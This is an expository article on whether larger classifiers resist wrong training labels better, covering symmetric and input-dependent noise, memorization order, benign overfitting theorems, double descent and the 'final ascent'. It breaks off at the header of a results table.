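# Whether larger models are more robust to wrong training labels

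## Wrong labels, memorization and what "robust" can mean

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as messages into spam and not spam. It learns from training examples, each of which pairs an input with a label naming its class. People or programs supply the labels, and some are wrong. Errors in the labels, as opposed to the inputs, are called label noise, and the noise rate is the share of training labels that are wrong.

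Larger models could plausibly be either more or less robust to wrong training labels. "Larger" usually means having more parameters (the values adjusted in training), which leave more room to store individual examples, including mislabeled ones. But larger models usually also have better features (internal descriptions of the input, such as "has whiskers"), which make the right pattern easier to find before the model memorizes the mistakes. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, found both positions in the literature. Some researchers report that deep networks withstand random label errors with no special treatment. Others point out that a large network can easily fit every wrong label, and suspect that a small one is more robust because it lacks the room to memorize them. Gu and colleagues guessed that the harm from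 wrong labels depends on the problem.

### Three kinds of wrong label

In symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the incorrect classes. For example, a volunteer sorting photographs into ten folders might sometimes drop one into the wrong folder, with each of the other nine equally likely. With $C$ classes and noise rate $e$, a label stays correct with probability $1-e$ and changes to each of the wrong classes with probability $e/(C-1)$.

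Experimenters define the noise rate in different ways, so rates from different papers may not be directly comparable. Some redraw a share $p$ of the labels at random from all $C$ classes, which leaves a few of the redrawn labels correct by chance. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the true noise rate in this case as $p(C-1)/C$, so "60% noise" on ten classes means 54% wrong labels.

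In class-conditional noise, the probability of each wrong label depends on the true class. Someone sorting dog photographs by breed may label many huskies as malamutes but none as poodles. A table of probabilities describes the whole process, with one row for each true class and one column for each label an example might receive. These probabilities don't depend on the individual photograph, so a sharp picture of a husky is as likely to be mislabeled as a dim one.

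Real annotators' mistakes often depend on the input. Annotators often mistake a handwritten 4 for a 9 if its top is closed, but rarely if it is open. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cancer patient whose biomarkers contradict each other, which makes a wrong diagnosis more likely. Such errors follow a rule that a model can learn, so "predictable errors" is a fair name for them.

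Gu and colleagues found that input-dependent errors resemble human errors more closely than random flips do. They trained a set of imperfect models, had them label images, and compared the results with human labels for 10,000 small photographs, about 50 per photograph. At an error rate of 13%, the distance from the human labels, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), was 0.207 for symmetric flips, 0.196 for class-conditional flips and 0.180 for the imperfect models. The order was the same at higher rates. The margins are modest, and the human annotators erred only about 4.8% of the time, so Gu and colleagues had to artificially raise the human error rate to make the comparison. Random flips remain popular mostly because experimenters can choose their rate.

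### Why random flips leave a signal

Symmetric noise can corrupt most of the labels and still leave the right answer in plain view. The true label remains the most common one as long as

$$1-e > \frac{e}{C-1}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad e < \frac{C-1}{C}.$$

In a dataset with ten classes and a noise rate of 0.6, about 40 of every hundred cat photographs are labeled "cat". If the other 60 labels are spread evenly over the nine remaining classes, each gets about 6.7. "Cat" is still six times as common as "dog" or "truck", so a model that predicts the most common label for this sort of picture will be right even though most of its training labels were wrong. With this kind of noise, the correct label remains the most common until the noise rate reaches 90% for ten classes, or 99.9% for a thousand.

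Oyen and colleagues derived this threshold for an ideal classifier that knows the exact probabilities, then checked it with a small neural network on artificial data with up to ten classes. Accuracy on correctly labeled test examples (clean test accuracy) held up until the noise rate neared the threshold, then fell steeply. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the same bound as the condition under which certain training objectives have the same best solution with and without the noise. *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) paraphrases such conditions as requiring that correct labels stay in the majority. "Majority" is loose, because the correct label only has to be more common than each wrong label, and 40% is enough in the example above.

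The argument is weaker when wrong labels are concentrated on a few classes. If the wrong labels for a class fall evenly on only $s$ other classes, the threshold drops to $s/(s+1)$, which is one half when they all fall on a single class. In that case, at a noise rate of 0.6, sixty of every hundred cats would be labeled "dog", and even the best possible learner would classify cats as dogs. When errors are predictable, a low overall noise rate doesn't guarantee that the correct label is the most common one for every kind of example. If annotators read most closed-top 4s as 9s, "9" is the most common label for that shape, even when only 2% of all labels are wrong.

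### Pattern first, mistakes later

Training pushes a network to match each label it sees rather than find the most common label. A network with enough parameters can reach interpolation, where it fits every training label, including the wrong ones. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), a standard image network (ResNet18) eventually fit nearly all the labels of the CIFAR-10 photograph collection at every level of symmetric noise, while its clean test accuracy fell. Here, memorizing a label means fitting it even though the general pattern in the data does not support it.

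Networks tend to learn the general pattern before they fit the wrong labels, an observation usually credited to *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017). A recent experiment in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) uses the same numbers as the worked example, with ten classes (handwritten digits) and 60% symmetric noise, and a network of about 670,000 parameters. After five passes through the training set, the network assigned the true digit to 94% of the mislabeled training images and had memorized at most 3% of the wrong labels. Clean test accuracy peaked at 94.8% around the fourth pass. After 200 passes it had fallen to 43.0%, and the network had memorized 97% of the wrong labels. A result can therefore depend on whether a researcher reports the best epoch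 or the last. The final 43% is close to the 40% of training labels that were right, which is roughly the accuracy one would get by copying the label of a single similar image instead of taking the most common label among many.

This order comes from how training adjusts the parameters. Each example pushes on them with a strength proportional to the gap between the model's current prediction and the example's label. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this effect in a linear model that separates two clouds of points. At first the gaps are about equal, so the total push follows the average example, and most examples have correct labels. As the model improves, the gaps on those examples close and their push fades. The wrong labels now differ from the predictions of a mostly correct model, so the push from mislabeled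 examples grows and eventually dominates. With ten classes and 60% noise, the correct labels are a minority, but symmetric errors push in nine different directions and partly cancel. Liu and colleagues saw the same sequence in a deep image network trained with 40% of its labels flipped.

A model can memorize wrong labels without losing the pattern in the correct ones. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on a reasoning task with 5% wrong labels. On the mislabeled examples, the model's early layers still computed the correct answer, and later layers overwrote it with the memorized one.

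Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, but there are exceptions. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 (add two numbers, keep the remainder after division by 113) and found that the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones. The same thing happened with handwritten digits. Liu and Lu used the entire training set for every update, whereas most practitioners use small random batches, as Baygorrea and Gomes did, so the result may come from their unusual training method. The other exception is harder to dismiss. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, collected wrongly labeled images from web searches. Accuracy fell much less between its peak and the end of training with these errors than with random flips. They concluded that networks may not learn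 patterns first on errors of that kind.

### Pretraining, and what "larger" means

Few developers now train a large model from scratch for a single task. They first pretrain it on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset made for the task. Image models are often pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, while language models are pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The wrong labels are usually in the smaller dataset. A pretrained model therefore already has features when fine-tuning begins, and it may need only a few examples to connect them to the right classes. Whether the features suit the task matters a good deal. Gu and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet slowed the loss of accuracy on everyday photographs as label noise increased, but brought no gain on microscope images of lymph nodes,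 which look nothing like ImageNet photographs.

One pretrained model can be "larger" than another in parameters, pretraining data, or compute (the total arithmetic used in training), and each affects robustness to wrong labels differently. The number of parameters sets how much a model can store, and pretraining data largely determine how good its features are. Extra compute may just mean longer training, which gives the model more time to memorize wrong labels. Arpit and colleagues define a network's effective capacity by its training procedure as well as its architecture, so it grows with both hidden units and training steps.

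A laboratory experiment can separate these factors. Liu and Lu varied only the width of their networks, from 17 to 4,097 hidden units, which raised the parameter count from about 6,000 to about 1.4 million. They kept the number of training examples at about 6,400 and the number of passes fixed, though compute still rose because each pass through a wider network takes more of it. Commercial models seldom allow such a clean comparison. The larger version of a language model has more parameters, took more compute to train and was often trained on more text, so if it copes better with wrong labels, any of these could be the cause. Below, "scale" means the number of parameters unless otherwise stated.

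### Four measures of robustness

In a made-up example, someone trains a small and a large model twice each, once with correct labels and once with some wrong labels, and tests all four on clean examples. The wrong labels lower the small model's accuracy from 80% to 76% and the large model's from 92% to 84%.

| Measure | Small model | Large model | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test accuracy after training on wrong labels | 76% | 84% | Large |
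| Drop from the clean-label run | 4 points | 8 points | Small |
| Growth factor of the error | 1.2 (20% to 24%) | 2 (8% to 16%) | Small |

The same four numbers therefore support both "larger models are more robust to label noise" and "label noise hurts larger models more." The large model still leads, but its lead shrinks from 12 points to 8. The top row is the relevant one for choosing a model to use. The other rows show whether wrong labels become a bigger problem as models grow. Here they do, because wrong labels account for half of the large model's remaining errors and a sixth of the small one's.

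Researchers had run into this conflict well before large neural networks made it pressing. Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015), in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, examined the relative loss of accuracy, which is the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy of the clean-label run. A coin-flipping classifier scores 50% on a balanced two-class problem however many training labels are wrong, so its relative loss is zero and it counts as perfectly robust. To address this, they proposed the equalized loss of accuracy, which divides the error under noise by the accuracy without noise. In the example, this gives 24/80 = 0.30 for the small model and 16/92 = 0.17 for the large one (lower is better), so the large model is more robust by this measure, while the small one is more robust by relative loss (5% against 8.7%). This is unsurprising, because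 the new measure depends mostly on the error under noise and so will usually agree with the top row of the table.

The drop in accuracy also has a weakness as a measure of robustness, because it tends to be larger where there is more accuracy to lose. Gu and colleagues found that as label noise grew, accuracy fell faster on telling cats from dogs, where clean labels gave 97.8%, than on the lymph-node images, where they gave 87.7%. They compared tasks, not model sizes, but a large model normally starts from a higher clean accuracy, so some of its extra drop may come from the starting point alone.

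The remaining measure is the share of wrong labels that the model has memorized, meaning the mislabeled training examples for which it predicts the same wrong label they carry. Computing it requires knowing which labels are wrong, and it needs a correction for chance. When Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40% of each digit's labels to the next digit up, the network matched 21% of the wrong labels after one pass through the training data, but it would have matched 19% without any regard to which images were mislabeled. The share also doesn't track how much the noise hurts test accuracy. As symmetric noise rose from 20% to 80%, the network still ended up memorizing 96% to 98% of the wrong labels, while its final clean test accuracy fell from 85.5% to 20.0%.

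## The case that larger models resist wrong labels better

A larger model could cope with wrong labels in two ways. Its better features could make the correct pattern so easy to fit that the model learns few of the mistakes. Or it could memorize every mistake but store them in spare dimensions, where they hardly affect predictions on new inputs. The feature argument is mostly about pretrained models. The storage argument is called benign overfitting, and several theorems support it, though they are about something slightly different from model size.

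### Good features make mistakes costly to fit

The simplest way to adapt a pretrained model is to freeze it and train only a linear classifier on its features. With two classes, say cats (+1) and dogs (−1), the classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "cat" if the total is positive. A standard model of the features is

$$x = y\mu + z,$$

where $y$ is the true label, $\mu$ points from the midpoint between the classes to the center of the cats, and $z$ is random scatter with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The length $\|\mu\|$ measures how well the features separate the classes.

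If $\|\mu\|$ is large, one weight vector pointing along $\mu$ fits nearly all the correct labels. A cat mislabeled "dog" lies among the correctly labeled cats, so fitting it takes a separate adjustment to the weights, built from the scatter $z$ of that one picture. Each mislabeled picture needs its own adjustment. Early in training, the weights move mainly along $\mu$ because most examples push them that way. If $\|\mu\|$ is small, the classes overlap and many correctly labeled cats lie on the dogs' side. These also need separate adjustments, and nothing in the features distinguishes them from the mislabeled pictures.

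To put numbers on this, take a very simple classifier whose weights are the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. A wrong label flips the sign of one example. At a noise rate of $e$, only a share $1-2e$ of the signal survives, while the scatter stays as large as before. With $n$ training examples and $p$ features, the error on correctly labeled test examples is about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{(1-2e)\|\mu\|^2}{\sqrt{(1-2e)^2\|\mu\|^2 + p/n}}\right),$$

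where $\Phi(-t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $-t$. For 100 examples and 100 features, this gives:

| Features | Error, all labels correct | Error, 30% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Well separated ($\|\mu\| = 3$) | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Poorly separated ($\|\mu\| = 1$) | 24% | 36% |

Wrong labels cost less than one point with good features and about twelve with poor ones. (Measured by the growth factor of the error, the order reverses, since 0.2% to 1.1% is a fivefold increase.)

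Real features show the same loss of signal. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026), a benchmark of large pretrained image models, reports that 40% wrong labels cut the average distance between classes from 10.88 to 4.45, while the average distance within a class barely changed (26.32 to 26.95). The network was frozen, so the wrong labels did not change the features, only how well the labels matched them.

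Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, explained why contrastive learning, a kind of pretraining without labels, produces well-separated features. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture and different features to different pictures. Xue and colleagues assumed that altered pictures from the same subclass (apples, say, within the class of fruit) resemble each other and that pictures from different subclasses do not. Under these assumptions, the features have one strong direction for each subclass and very little in any other direction, and the strong directions line up with the correct labels.

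A linear classifier on such features can memorize very little. Wrong labels add to its error mainly through a term proportional to the number of subclasses divided by the number of examples, a ratio of 1 to 5,000 for ten subclasses and 50,000 pictures. Model size matters because the theorem assumes that pretraining reached its best possible solution, which larger networks approach more easily. Xue and colleagues also report that larger networks' features were more robust in their experiments.

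The protection is weaker when training can change the whole network. In that case, Xue and colleagues found that contrastive pretraining improved accuracy before the network overfit the wrong labels. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) proves a related result for overparameterized networks, which have more parameters than training examples. As long as the parameters stay close to their starting values, these networks fit the correct labels and essentially ignore the wrong ones.

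Freezing a pretrained network and training only a linear classifier on its features doesn't guarantee robustness to wrong labels. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this approach on three image networks, using 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. EfficientNet-B0, which had the best features, reached 88.8% clean test accuracy with correct labels but only 49.0% with 40% symmetric label noise. ResNet-18 had worse features (82.6% with correct labels) but fell only to 64.0% with the same noise.

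EfficientNet-B0 describes each picture with 1,280 features, against 512 for ResNet-18. But about 99% of the information that separated the classes lay in 40 directions, and the classifier used the others to fit wrong labels. When Wang and Zhang kept only the 60 strongest directions, accuracy recovered to 85.0%. Tuning the penalty on large weights using 1,000 correctly labeled pictures gave slightly higher accuracy, 85.9%, against 78.6% for ResNet-18 with the same treatment. So the better features gave higher accuracy under noise, but only when the classifier was prevented from using the leftover directions.

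### Spare dimensions as storage

In that experiment the classifier had fewer features than training examples, and the leftover directions did a lot of damage. In benign overfitting, features far outnumber examples, and the damage can almost disappear.

If the shared direction gives a typical cat a score of +1, fitting the wrong label on the mislabeled cat requires a score of −1 for that one picture. Subtracting $2z/\|z\|^2$ from the weights, where $z$ is the picture's scatter, makes this exception. With $p$ dimensions, $\|z\|^2$ is about $p$, and the overlap between this picture's scatter and that of an unrelated picture is typically only about $\sqrt{p}$, so the exception shifts the score of a new picture by about $2/\sqrt{p}$. Thirty exceptions partly cancel, and together they shift it by about $2\sqrt{30/p}$. This shift is 0.35 with 1,000 dimensions but only 0.035 with 100,000, which is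 small next to a score of 1.

Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, compare the irrelevant dimensions to slack variables, which are added to an optimization problem to absorb constraint violations. They also prove that, with enough dimensions, the training loss on any one example stays within a constant factor of the loss on any other, so a mislabeled example can't dominate training.

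The ease of memorizing exceptions also has a drawback. A linear classifier trained for long enough on the usual (logistic) loss converges to the maximum-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the side of its label. Using the shared direction adds about $1/\|\mu\|^2$ to the vector's squared length. Memorizing all $n$ examples individually, including the correctly labeled ones, adds about $n/p$. Once $p$ exceeds roughly $n\|\mu\|^2$, memorizing everything gives a shorter vector, and the solution relies less and less on the pattern as $p$ grows. Extra dimensions therefore help only if the signal is strong enough relative to their number.

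### The theorem of Wen, Teng and Zhang

How many spare dimensions does it take? Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, studied the same model of the data, $x = y\mu + z$ with Gaussian scatter, and flipped each label with probability $e$. They trained a linear classifier, so the number of parameters equals the number of dimensions $p$. Earlier theorems had let $p$ grow much faster than $n$. Wen and colleagues instead held the overparameterization ratio $r = p/n$ fixed at some value above 1, and they required $\|\mu\|$ to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$. With high probability:

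1. If all labels are correct, fitting every one of them is harmless. The test error shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows.
2. If some labels are wrong, the classifier that fits them all keeps a positive clean test error, however large $n$ gets.
3. With the same wrong labels, some classifier from the first pass through the data has a clean test error that does shrink toward zero. Stopping early therefore avoids the problem.

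The second part comes with an explicit lower bound:

$$\text{clean test error} \;\ge\; \min\left\{\Phi(-2),\; \frac{e}{c\,r}\exp\left(-\frac{c\,r}{e}\right)\right\}.$$

The constant $c$ is unspecified in the theorem, and $\Phi(-2)$ is about 2.3%. The number of examples does not appear in the formula, so doubling the data and the parameters together does not change the floor. The floor falls quickly as $r$ grows, because doubling $r$ halves the fraction and squares the exponential.

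The proof uses the average of all the cats mislabeled "dog". A classifier that fits the wrong labels gives each of these cats a "dog" score, so their average gets one too. Averaging cancels most of the scatter, so this average lies within a distance of order $\sqrt{r/e}$ of the true center of the cats. The boundary between the classes must pass between the center and this average, so it is also within that distance of the center, and a fixed share of new cats will fall on the wrong side. With more dimensions per example, more scatter remains in the average, so the boundary can be farther from the center.

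If the constant in that distance is 1 and the noise rate is 20%, the argument gives a minimum error of about 1.3% at $r=1$, 0.08% at $r=2$ and 0.0004% at $r=4$.

The third part connects to the simple classifier from the table. Wen and colleagues show that after one pass with small steps, the weights are close to the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. That sum contains no exceptions because training has not run long enough to build any.

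### Does the error itself fall as models grow?

A falling lower bound is consistent with an error that stays high. To show that the error falls, one needs an upper bound, and most of the known ones assume that $p$ grows faster than $n$. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved one for neural networks with one hidden layer, trained until they fit every label. Against test labels that contain the same kind of noise, so that an error of about $e$ is unavoidable, they showed that

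$$\text{test error} \;\le\; e + 2\exp\left(-\frac{n\|\mu\|^4}{C\,p}\right),$$

where $C$ is a large constant. The conditions are demanding. The dimension $p$ must be at least of order $n^2\log n$, which for a thousand examples means about seven million even before the constant. It must also be at least of order $n\|\mu\|^2$, and the noise rate must be small.

Chatterji and Long had proved a similar bound for linear classifiers, and Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, weakened the first condition to about $n\log n$ for Gaussian data, or roughly 7,000 dimensions for a thousand examples. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) shows that two-layer networks can need even fewer, with $p$ only proportional to $n$, if the signal is strong relative to the scatter. If the signal is weak, overfitting does harm. The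 strong-signal finding is compatible with Wen and colleagues' result, since an error that never reaches zero can still be very small.

These theorems show that a model can fit every wrong label with little harm to its accuracy on new data, but not that a bigger model does better. In the bound above, $p$ is in the denominator inside the exponential, so if $\|\mu\|$ stays the same, the guarantee gets worse as $p$ grows. For Frei and colleagues, $p$ is the number of inputs to the network. Their result holds for any number of hidden units, and widening the network doesn't change the bound.

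Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, settled the linear case with upper and lower bounds that match up to constants. For a fixed noise rate, the error beyond the unavoidable part rises and falls with

$$\frac{e}{r} + \frac{1}{\|\mu\|^2} + \frac{r}{\|\mu\|^4}.$$

The first term is the harm from wrong labels, and it shrinks as the number of dimensions per example grows, as the storage argument predicts. The last term reflects the drawback of easy memorization, and it grows. If the signal stays fixed, the sum is smallest when the ratio of dimensions to examples is about $\sqrt{e}\,\|\mu\|^2$, and beyond that point extra dimensions hurt. The theorem also requires $p$ to be at least of order $n^2$, so within its range, more dimensions help only when $\|\mu\|^2$ is larger than about $n/\sqrt{e}$, which is a very strong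 signal.

Chatterji and Long saw the same pattern in a simulation with 100 training examples, 5% of them mislabeled. The first 100 features each matched the true label 70% of the time, and the rest were random. As the number of features grew from 100 to 3,000, test error first fell and then rose, although the classifier always fit every training label. In simulations by Wen and colleagues, a weak signal combined with a high ratio also led to errors, even when all the labels were correct.

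If each new dimension instead adds the same amount of signal, $\|\mu\|^2$ grows in proportion to $p$. With $n$ fixed, all three terms then shrink in proportion to $1/p$, so a larger model is always better. The storage argument therefore depends on the feature argument. Spare dimensions let a model absorb wrong labels with little harm, but adding more helps only while the model's features keep improving, or until the ratio reaches its best value.

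### From linear models to ImageNet

A linear classifier has as many parameters as inputs, but a deep network doesn't, and Wen and colleagues write that the relation between parameter counts in the two settings remains unclear. These theorems on benign overfitting also don't include pretraining. The features are fixed in advance, and the weights start from zero or small random values.

Wen and colleagues also doubt that real networks have enough spare parameters. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet for 500 passes through the data instead of the usual 90. The training loss kept falling, but the test loss rose, and the best model came from the middle of the run. A smaller network, ResNet-18, did not get worse in this way on CIFAR-10, although it fit all of its training data. ResNet-50 has on the order of ten million parameters and ImageNet has about a million training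 pictures, so there are only about ten parameters per picture. ImageNet also contains many mislabeled pictures and pictures that show several kinds of object. Wen and colleagues conjecture that these label errors and the low ratio of parameters to pictures explain the difference.

The run fits their theorem less well than it first appears. At a ratio of ten and a noise rate of 20%, the lower bound (again with the constant set to 1) is less than one in a trillion, far too small to account for visible overfitting. The theorem also concerns the share of wrong predictions, but the plot shows the loss, which can rise just because a model becomes overconfident. The run used only one network on ImageNet, so it can't show how a larger one would have done.

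The evidence that noisy labels are to blame is stronger on CIFAR-10. When Wen and colleagues flipped between 10% and 60% of its labels, test accuracy rose and then fell sharply, and the fall was steeper with more noise. They also trained a small language model on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, and it overfit badly. They had expected this because several words can often come next in a sentence, which makes the "correct" next word a noisy label. Wen and colleagues tested size most directly by widening a network on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped, and the wider versions ended training with higher accuracy.

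## The case that larger models are hurt more by wrong labels

Wen and colleagues found that wider versions of an image network did better when 20% of the training labels were flipped. When 60% or 80% are flipped, wider networks can do worse. The argument for why starts from the fact that a network needs enough capacity to memorize wrong labels.

### Room for any labels

The best-known demonstration that networks have room to memorize wrong labels is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Zhang and colleagues. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random class, so the labels had no relation to the images, and trained standard image networks with unchanged settings. The networks still fit the training set perfectly. They also fit it perfectly when only some of the labels were random. As the noise rate approached 100%, test error rose to 90%, the error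 rate of random guessing with ten classes.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a lack of capacity can't be the reason these networks do well on correctly labeled images. If they could only learn simple functions, they would have had a high training error on random labels, but their error was close to zero.

However, a dataset of random labels has no pattern for a better network to find, so it can't show whether doubling a network's width makes it perform worse when a fifth of the labels are wrong. Answering that requires experiments that vary network size.

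### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows, falling while the model learns the underlying pattern and rising once it starts to fit chance details of the training set. For large networks, the error often falls again after this rise, and the full curve is called double descent. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) traced it in *Deep Double Descent* by training ResNet18 networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data.

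The peak between the two descents lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit every training label. If a curve with ten adjustable coefficients must pass through ten points, only one curve will fit, and a single misplaced point will bend it everywhere. With a thousand coefficients, countless curves fit, and some of them follow the trend except for a narrow spike at the misplaced point. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that networks behave in much the same way. At the threshold there is effectively one way to fit the data, and beyond it, training finds a way that absorbs the noise. Theory supports this intuition only for linear models.

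Wrong labels raise the peak. On CIFAR-10, the error only leveled off near the threshold when the labels were correct, but it peaked there when label noise was added. Noise also moves the peak toward larger models, because a model needs more parameters to fit labels that don't follow the pattern. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reproduced both effects on CIFAR-10 with a five-layer network at 10% and 20% label noise.

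Over some range of sizes, a larger model does worse, and label noise widens the gap. To locate this range, Nakkiran and colleagues define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error (in practice, they use 10% as the cutoff). They conjecture that making a model larger helps when this number is well below or well above the number of training examples, and can hurt only when the two are close. Stopping training early usually removes the peak in test error.

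Because the threshold depends on the number of examples, more data also moves the peak toward larger models. A model that was past the peak can end up at it when its training set grows. In one translation experiment, some models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

None of this is evidence against very large models. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments with 10% and 20% noise, the error kept falling as models grew past the size at which it peaked, and *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) describes the error as often lowest at infinite size. On this account, a model hurt by its size would improve if it were made larger.

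### The final ascent

*The Final Ascent* (Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) is the main paper making this case. The three researchers, who also explained why contrastive pretraining protects against wrong labels, argue that when label noise is high relative to the number of examples, test loss eventually rises again as a network widens. They call this rise the final ascent. A revised version of the paper appeared in 2024 as *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*.

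Their theorem concerns a small model that allows exact calculation. Each input $x$ has $d$ random features with variance $1/d$. The correct label is the weighted sum $x^\top\theta$, which has a variance of about 1, and the training label is $y = x^\top\theta + \epsilon$, where the error $\epsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. "Label noise" here is an error added to a number, not a swap of classes. The network has $p$ hidden units. Its first layer is a matrix $W$ of random numbers that training never changes, and the second layer $\beta$ minimizes

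$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\beta^\top W x_i - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|^2.$$

Statisticians call this random-feature ridge regression, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights.

The risk is the average squared error on new examples with correct labels. Imagine repeating the experiment many times, each time with a new training set and a new random first layer. The squared bias is the squared gap between the average prediction and the correct label. The variance is the scatter of the predictions around their average, and it has two parts: the scatter that correct labels would also produce (clean variance), and the scatter that label errors add (noise variance). So

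$$\text{Risk} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}_{\text{clean}} + \text{Variance}_{\text{noise}}.$$

Xue and colleagues let $n$, $d$ and $p$ all go to infinity, with $n$ growing fastest. They keep three quantities fixed: the relative width $\gamma = p/d$, the noise-to-sample-size ratio $\kappa = \sigma^2 d/n$, and the rescaled penalty $\lambda_0 = \lambda d/n$. Their formula for the noise variance simplifies to

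$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\left(\gamma + 2\lambda_0 + 1 - D - \frac{\lambda_0(\gamma+\lambda_0+1)}{D}\right), \quad\text{where}\quad D = \sqrt{(\gamma+\lambda_0-1)^2 + 4\lambda_0}.$$

Without a penalty ($\lambda_0 = 0$), $D$ becomes $|\gamma - 1|$ and the last fraction becomes zero, so the expression reduces to $\kappa\min(p/d, 1)$. The noise variance rises linearly until there are as many hidden units as input features, then stays at $\kappa$. With $\lambda_0 = 0.05$, it levels off more gradually and is about $0.42\kappa$ at $p/d = 0.5$, $0.71\kappa$ at 1, $0.91\kappa$ at 2 and $0.99\kappa$ at 10.

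The bias falls as the network widens, and the clean variance rises and then falls. With $\lambda_0 = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 0.64$, which are values that Xue and colleagues plot, the sum works out as follows:

| Relative width $p/d$ | Squared bias | Clean variance | Noise variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.294 | 0.212 | 0.270 | 0.776 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.455 | 0.566 |
| 1.2 | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.502 | 0.548 |
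| 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.584 | 0.588 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.633 | 0.633 |

The risk is lowest at a relative width of about 1.2. At that width the bias and the clean variance are already nearly zero, so widening the network further barely reduces them, while the noise variance keeps growing.

### Why width hurts in the theorem

The formula is an average over the $d$ directions of the input. The random first layer passes on each direction with some strength $s$, and ridge regression then recovers a share $a = s/(s+\lambda_0)$ of the true coefficient in that direction. It also picks up the same share of the noise. Each direction therefore adds

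$$(1-a)^2 + \kappa a^2$$

to the risk, where the first term is lost signal and the second is noise. The sum is smallest at $a = 1/(1+\kappa)$, or 0.61 for $\kappa = 0.64$. With labels this noisy, the best learner discounts what it sees by about 40%. As the network widens, $s$ grows roughly in proportion to $p/d$ while the penalty stays the same, so $a$ approaches 1 and the discount disappears.

In this model, the harm comes from a fixed penalty that has less effect as the network grows, not from width itself. Without a penalty, the risk at $\kappa = 0.64$ falls from 1 to 0.64 as $p/d$ rises to 1, then stays flat. If the penalty grows with width, as $\lambda_0 = \kappa p/d$, the risk of very wide networks approaches $\kappa/(1+\kappa) = 0.39$. No narrower network can achieve a lower risk with any penalty, because every direction already contributes as little to the risk as possible. In the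 theorem's setting, someone who tunes the penalty for each width has no reason to prefer a small network.

The noise variance also levels off at a ceiling of $\kappa$, the textbook error of ordinary linear regression with $d$ coefficients and $n$ noisy examples. In the table, an infinitely wide network has a risk of 0.64, about 17% higher than the 0.548 at the best width. A network with half as many hidden units as input features has an even higher risk.

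A value of $\kappa = 0.64$ also implies very poor labels. With ten examples per input feature, the variance of the label errors would be 6.4, more than six times the variance of the correct labels.

Two more assumptions limit what the theorem can explain. First, the network is linear, so hidden units beyond the first $d$ don't let it express any new function. With far more examples than features, it also can't fit individual labels, so the theorem covers noise that distorts the general pattern but not memorization. Second, the first layer is random and frozen, so a wider network never learns better features. Learning better features is the main advantage the other side claims for larger models.

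A second theorem concerns density, the share of a network's weights left after random removal before training. Xue and colleagues study a three-layer linear network in which only the middle layer learns. Keeping a share $\alpha$ of its weights has exactly the same effect as replacing $\lambda_0$ with $\lambda_0/\alpha$. Removing 90% of the weights therefore has the effect of raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.5, which lowers the best achievable risk in the example from 0.548 to about 0.455 and raises the best relative width from 1.2 to about 2.

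### Experiments with real networks

Xue and colleagues then looked for the final ascent in networks whose layers are all trained. They used two-layer networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have ten and a hundred classes. The table lists where the ascent in test loss appeared as they widened the networks. Two of its rows cover ELR and DivideMix, training methods designed to resist wrong labels.

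| Training examples | Method | Noise | No ascent at | Ascent at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
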